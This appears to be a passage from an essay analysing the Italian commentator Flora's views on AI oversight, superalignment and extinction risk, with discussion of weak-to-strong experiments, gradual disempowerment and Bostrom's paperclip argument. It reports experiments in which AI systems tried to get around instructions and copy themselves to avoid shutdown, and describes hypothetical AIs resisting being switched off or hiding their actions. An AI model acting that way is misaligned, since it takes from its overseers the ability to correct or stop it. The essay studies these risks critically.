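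Flora and Tafani are closer on who should set the standards. Flora wanted ethics experts at his proposed national forum, and Tafani would probably ask who pays them and who can overrule them. Leo raises a similar difficulty in the paragraph that Benanti singled out, and Flora has good reason to take it seriously because he admires the encyclical's attack on concentrated power. The Poste case shows the kind of oversight that best withstands Tafani's suspicion, because the Garante does not depend on the company for money and could order it to stop.

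Tafani's argument is harder to accept as a rule for every statistical system. Bank staff also generalise from groups, and nobody can test their judgement on thousands of identical cases. Giving up statistical tools against malware would leave customers in both groups more exposed to theft, and the bank can quickly correct a false alarm by checking the phone. Her argument is much stronger where a system predicts what a person will do, as when an employer or lender rejects someone because similar people did badly in the past. No quick check can disprove that prediction, and a rejected applicant may never get the chance to prove it wrong.

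## Extinction and loss of control: from the 2024 testimony to the September 2026 interview

Flora's argument about beginners assumed that AI still makes the mistakes an intern would. In the second half of his January 2024 testimony, he dropped that assumption and asked the deputies to consider AI that does a job better than the people in charge of it. He was concerned with how people can keep such a system in line with their aims once they can no longer judge its work, and he did not bring up extinction.

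### The dog and its master

Flora started from a remark that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had posted online a few months earlier. Sutskever wrote that anyone who values intelligence above all other human qualities has hard times ahead. Flora said the sentence had stopped his breath for a moment.

Flora then predicted that AI would outdo people in single fields "much, much earlier" than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across the whole range of mental work, would arrive. People who fear AGI tend to picture *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called the single-field systems imminent and named medicine, physics, the synthesis of chemical compounds and finance.

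When he teaches, he illustrates the resulting problem by asking how a dog can teach its master, with humans as the dog. A dog at the vet's cannot tell a painful treatment that will cure it from one that will harm it, and people may be in the same position when an AI system proposes a drug or an investment they cannot evaluate. The analogy leaves out that people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can, for now, switch them off.

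Flora's word for the task, superalignment, was then fairly new. OpenAI had popularized it in July 2023 by setting up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, four months after the hearing. Flora never expected a final solution and described superalignment as a continuing search for balance. He also asked people not to impose limits that would keep AI from tasks beyond human ability, even though such limits would make supervision much easier.

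### How the forecast has held up

Progress in mathematics, which was not on Flora's list, shows how fast AI moved in the direction he predicted. In July 2024, six months after the hearing, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which was enough for a silver medal. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five, enough for gold. Some contestants scored higher that year, but models have improved since.

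Olympiad problems have definite answers, but researchers also have to choose which problems are worth working on. Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to medicine or finance, where the right answer depends on how patients and markets behave.

Flora was less accurate about the kind of system involved. He spoke of AI that surpasses people in "precise and specific" sectors, as if each field would get its own system. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fit that description because DeepMind built them for mathematics, but the models that reached the gold standard a year later were general-purpose. If one such model overtakes experts in field after field, the interval between superhuman AI in single fields and AGI will not be long, and people will have less time to practise supervising the first before they face the second.

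### Whether the less capable party can supervise

Flora's main safeguards were regular checks on whether AI systems meet ethical goals, corrections where they do not, and a "human in the loop", meaning a person who stays involved in the system's decisions. For high-risk systems, the AI Act similarly requires human overseers who can understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. In *Il controllo umano sull’IA è sempre necessario?*, Manis (2026) questions whether human oversight is always necessary. Manis notes that researchers often treat it as a basic safeguard beyond high-risk systems too, though its form and intensity can vary.

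The harder question for Flora is whether keeping a human in the loop works. It suits an AI that resembles a digital intern, because the supervisor knows more than the intern does. It is poorly suited to an AI that is to humans as a master is to a dog, yet Flora recommended it to the deputies within minutes of making that comparison.

Experiments support this doubt. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 studies. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a weaker reviewer overrules some correct answers and lets some wrong ones through. But these studies measured performance, and an employer may still want a person present to take responsibility or halt the system.

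A less capable reviewer can do well when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 does. AlphaProof wrote its Olympiad proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof, and cannot follow all of it, can still rely on it once she has checked that the Lean statement is the one she wanted to prove.

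A physicist who doubts an AI system's calculation can check it by redoing it, but a surgeon often can't check an AI system's advice this way. If the system advises against an operation and she operates anyway, she sees how the patient fares but never learns what would have happened without surgery, so she may overrule good advice for years before the pattern becomes clear.

OpenAI's superalignment team had tested something very like Flora's dog question. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to language tasks. They then trained the much larger GPT-4 on the small model's labels for new examples, including its mistakes. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the labels, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than the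 small model. This was probably because GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and needed the labels only to learn what the task was.

So a weaker model can train a stronger one, like a dog teaching its master, provided the stronger model already has the ability being taught. But GPT-4 still performed worse than it did when trained on correct labels, and the method worked much less well for training a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to teaching human values. The experiment also didn't test a model that was trying to mislead its teacher.

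Flora devoted one sentence to calling for research into AI that can understand human values and take them into account, which comes closest to addressing the problem he described.

### The national assembly

Flora ended his testimony by calling for the States General of AI, the national assembly that he also wanted to find the money for reskilling. Italian politicians use the term "States General" for large consultative gatherings. The assembly would discuss how to make AI follow ethical norms, who should supervise it, and how the economy and education should adapt. He also wanted AI's creators, users and regulators to talk openly with the public and each other.

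Such an assembly could argue in public about which values an AI system should follow, which engineers cannot do. But Flora gave it no powers, and he did not say who would call it or whether its conclusions would bind anyone. The foreign companies that build the most capable models could ignore an Italian assembly more easily than an EU law. The experts also could not tell whether a model follows the values they agreed on without getting access to it and testing it.

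Italy has since taken a more conventional approach. In September 2025 parliament passed a general AI law that assigns supervision to two existing agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity.

### The *Leggo* interview

By September 2026, an Italian commentator on AI could hardly avoid the subject of extinction. Il Post reported on 12 September that researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over the preceding weeks, accusing the companies of underestimating the dangers, and that some of them had warned that an out-of-control AI could soon destroy humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed.

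Two days later Leggo published its interview with Flora. A short summary on the news aggregator Libero 24x7 gives his conclusions but not his reasons. He said AI will not exterminate us but will make us useless "one contract at a time". He also said it could escape human control, though not as it does in films, and that it needs stricter control. He thought the right historical comparison was a kind of petrol, not the atomic bomb. The summary cuts off at "la benzina al", where the next word is almost certainly *piombo* (lead).

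A professor at Sapienza University took a similar position on the same day. He told Leccese (2026), in *IA fuori controllo, l'umanità è a rischio?*, that people were not facing the Terminator but that regulation urgently needed to keep up with the technology. He added that economic interests make it difficult to slow the race.

The phrase about contracts is the most original part of the interview. A company that lets a translator's contract lapse and uses AI for the next job dismisses nobody. Kettmaier (2026) had described the same mechanism a month earlier in *Estinzioni, sei futuri in cui non muore nessuno per colpa della AI*. He imagines six futures, which he offers as possibilities to avoid rather than as predictions. In them, without any plot or technical failure, people make decisions that each seem reasonable but add up to a result that nobody would have chosen.

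If this process went far enough, it could become a loss of control. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and labour, and employers depend on staff who can refuse to work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state step by step as AI replaces them, even if no machine ever rebels. They think this could lead to an existential catastrophe.

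The two halves of Flora's headline are therefore not clear alternatives, and others have listed them together. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025) describes a statement whose signatories, including the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am, asked governments to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence. They feared economic obsolescence, loss of liberties, loss of control and possible extinction. L'Indipendente found the statement terse and somewhat alarmist.

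### Leaded petrol and the atomic bomb

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Workers who made it began to die within a few years, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through every city. The companies kept selling it and paid for much of the research into its safety. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and average blood lead levels in young American children fell by about three quarters between the late 1970s and around 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

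Leaded petrol is a good model for the harms Flora usually discusses. It was useful, and its makers did not set out to hurt anyone. The harm to each person was usually too small to notice, which made it easy to deny, but the harm to the whole population was enormous. Consumers could do little about it alone, because they breathed the fumes of other people's cars. An applicant who never gets a first job, or a bank customer whose app collects too much data, is in a similar position. The comparison also supports regulation without appealing to doomsday, since the rules on leaded petrol worked once governments adopted them.

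It is less comforting than it looks, because regulation ended most of the exposure but could not undo the damage to people who had grown up with it. The same would apply to a generation that never learned a profession.

The comparison with leaded petrol fails if AI can go wrong suddenly. Governments had decades to notice the harm from lead, argue about it and change course. A highly capable AI system might hide what it was doing or resist being switched off, and a single failure might leave nobody able to write better rules afterwards. That is why people compare AI to the atomic bomb instead. In *Così l'AI ci salverà dall'Apocalisse che ci ha appena annunciato*, Taddio (2026) writes that every age seems to have its own end of the world, and that after the Second World War it was the atomic bomb. The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the fear was foolish, because the fear also led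 governments to sign treaties and set up emergency hotlines, which may have helped prevent a war.

The bomb is a poor comparison in other ways. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, whereas AI is spreading through ordinary commerce, as petrol did, and businesses use it for routine tasks such as answering customers' emails. A policy modelled only on arms control would miss most of AI's effects.

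Governments can also prepare for more than one danger at once. In *Come sopravvivere all'apocalisse artificiale*, Puliafito (2026) complains that three years of alarms about AI have produced much confusion and few remedies, and recalls that the US Centers for Disease Control published advice for a zombie pandemic in 2011. Hurricane season was about to begin, and anyone with enough water, food and medicine for a zombie pandemic would also be ready for a storm. Some measures for AI are useful against several dangers in the same way. Requiring companies to report serious incidents and to be able to shut systems down quickly helps with a biased hiring program as well as with one that escapes control.

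### The case for taking extinction seriously

In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a well-known argument for the risk of extinction, which Il Post retells for Italian readers. In his scenario, an extremely powerful AI has a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers raw materials by every available means, and it stops anyone from switching it off because it would then make fewer paperclips. It keeps expanding production until it has turned all matter, including humans, into paperclips.

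The story does not require hatred or consciousness, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A small mistake in the goal can therefore matter a great deal if the system is powerful enough. According to Il Post, most of the people it calls apocalyptic fear more ordinary causes than an uprising of millions of robots, above all that developers will fail to foresee how their systems will behave.

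This makes Flora's phrase "not as in films" less reassuring. He is right about the films, but Bostrom's argument doesn't resemble them. To reject that argument, Flora would need a reason to think that AI will never become powerful enough, that people will notice the problem in time, or that superalignment will succeed.

Today's models learn from human writing and usually grasp what a request means, so a literal-minded paperclip maker is a poor description of them. But a model can understand what people want and still not do it. In experiments, AI systems have tried to get around instructions and to copy themselves to another computer to avoid being shut down. Il Post calls these very elementary forms of the behaviour and considers the extreme scenarios, such as an AI that spreads an incurable virus, far beyond what AI can do now.

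The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has studied AI since 1985, bases his argument on how much is at stake. Creatori di Futuro's *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio, tra i padri dell’intelligenza artificiale* quotes him asking whether you would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Few people would, and the argument holds even at a much lower risk. If the risk were one in a thousand, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose about one plane a day.

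Airlines can calculate their risk from millions of past flights, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so any figure for the risk from AI is a judgement. Because of that uncertainty, the headline's claim that "AI will not exterminate us" also needs much more evidence than the published summary contains. Adding "probably" to the claim would leave room for strong precautions.

### Cingolani and the people who use AI

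Roberto Cingolani, a physicist who served as a minister under Mario Draghi and later ran the defence company Leonardo, by contrast told Ucciero that AI has neither the instinct nor the ambition to dominate the world, and that the problem is who uses it. HuffPost's Italian edition published the interview, *Roberto Cingolani*, on 15 September.

Cingolani is probably right that AI lacks anything like an animal's drive for dominance. But Bostrom's paperclip maker takes over without such a drive, because control is useful for its goal. Cingolani's point is stronger as a reminder that people can do great harm with a system that obeys them perfectly. Better alignment would not help in that case and might make things worse, because the system would carry out a bad order more reliably.

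The disagreement matters for policy because governments can concentrate on who gets access to powerful AI and on punishing abuse only if users are the whole problem. If a system can also escape its users' control, governments need rules for how companies build and test it, even when every user means well. Flora is between the two positions. His podcast episodes on Poste Italiane and Apple cover how organisations use technology, which is Cingolani's subject, but he told Leggo that loss of control was possible.

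### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Flora gives a verdict on extinction in the 2026 interview, which is his clearest change since the 2024 testimony. In 2024 he mentioned films about killer machines only to turn the deputies' attention to AI in individual fields. The change may have more to do with being asked a new question than with a new opinion, since the resignations and Amodei's article had put extinction in the news.

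He also sounds gloomier about work. In 2024 he proposed reskilling to help workers adapt. In the 2026 headline, AI makes people "useless", a problem that retraining may not solve. But a headline is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, and he may still recommend training as strongly as before. His call for "stricter control" sounds firmer than the dialogue and monitoring he proposed to parliament, but the summary has no details on what he would add to the existing rules.

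In both the 2024 testimony and the 2026 interview, Flora dismissed the film version of the danger, wanted public oversight and gave most weight to harm that comes through ordinary work. He also still thinks people could lose control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with his new confidence about extinction. If humans are to AI as a dog is to its master, they depend on AI's goodwill, and in 2024 Flora told the deputies that securing that goodwill was still an unsolved problem.
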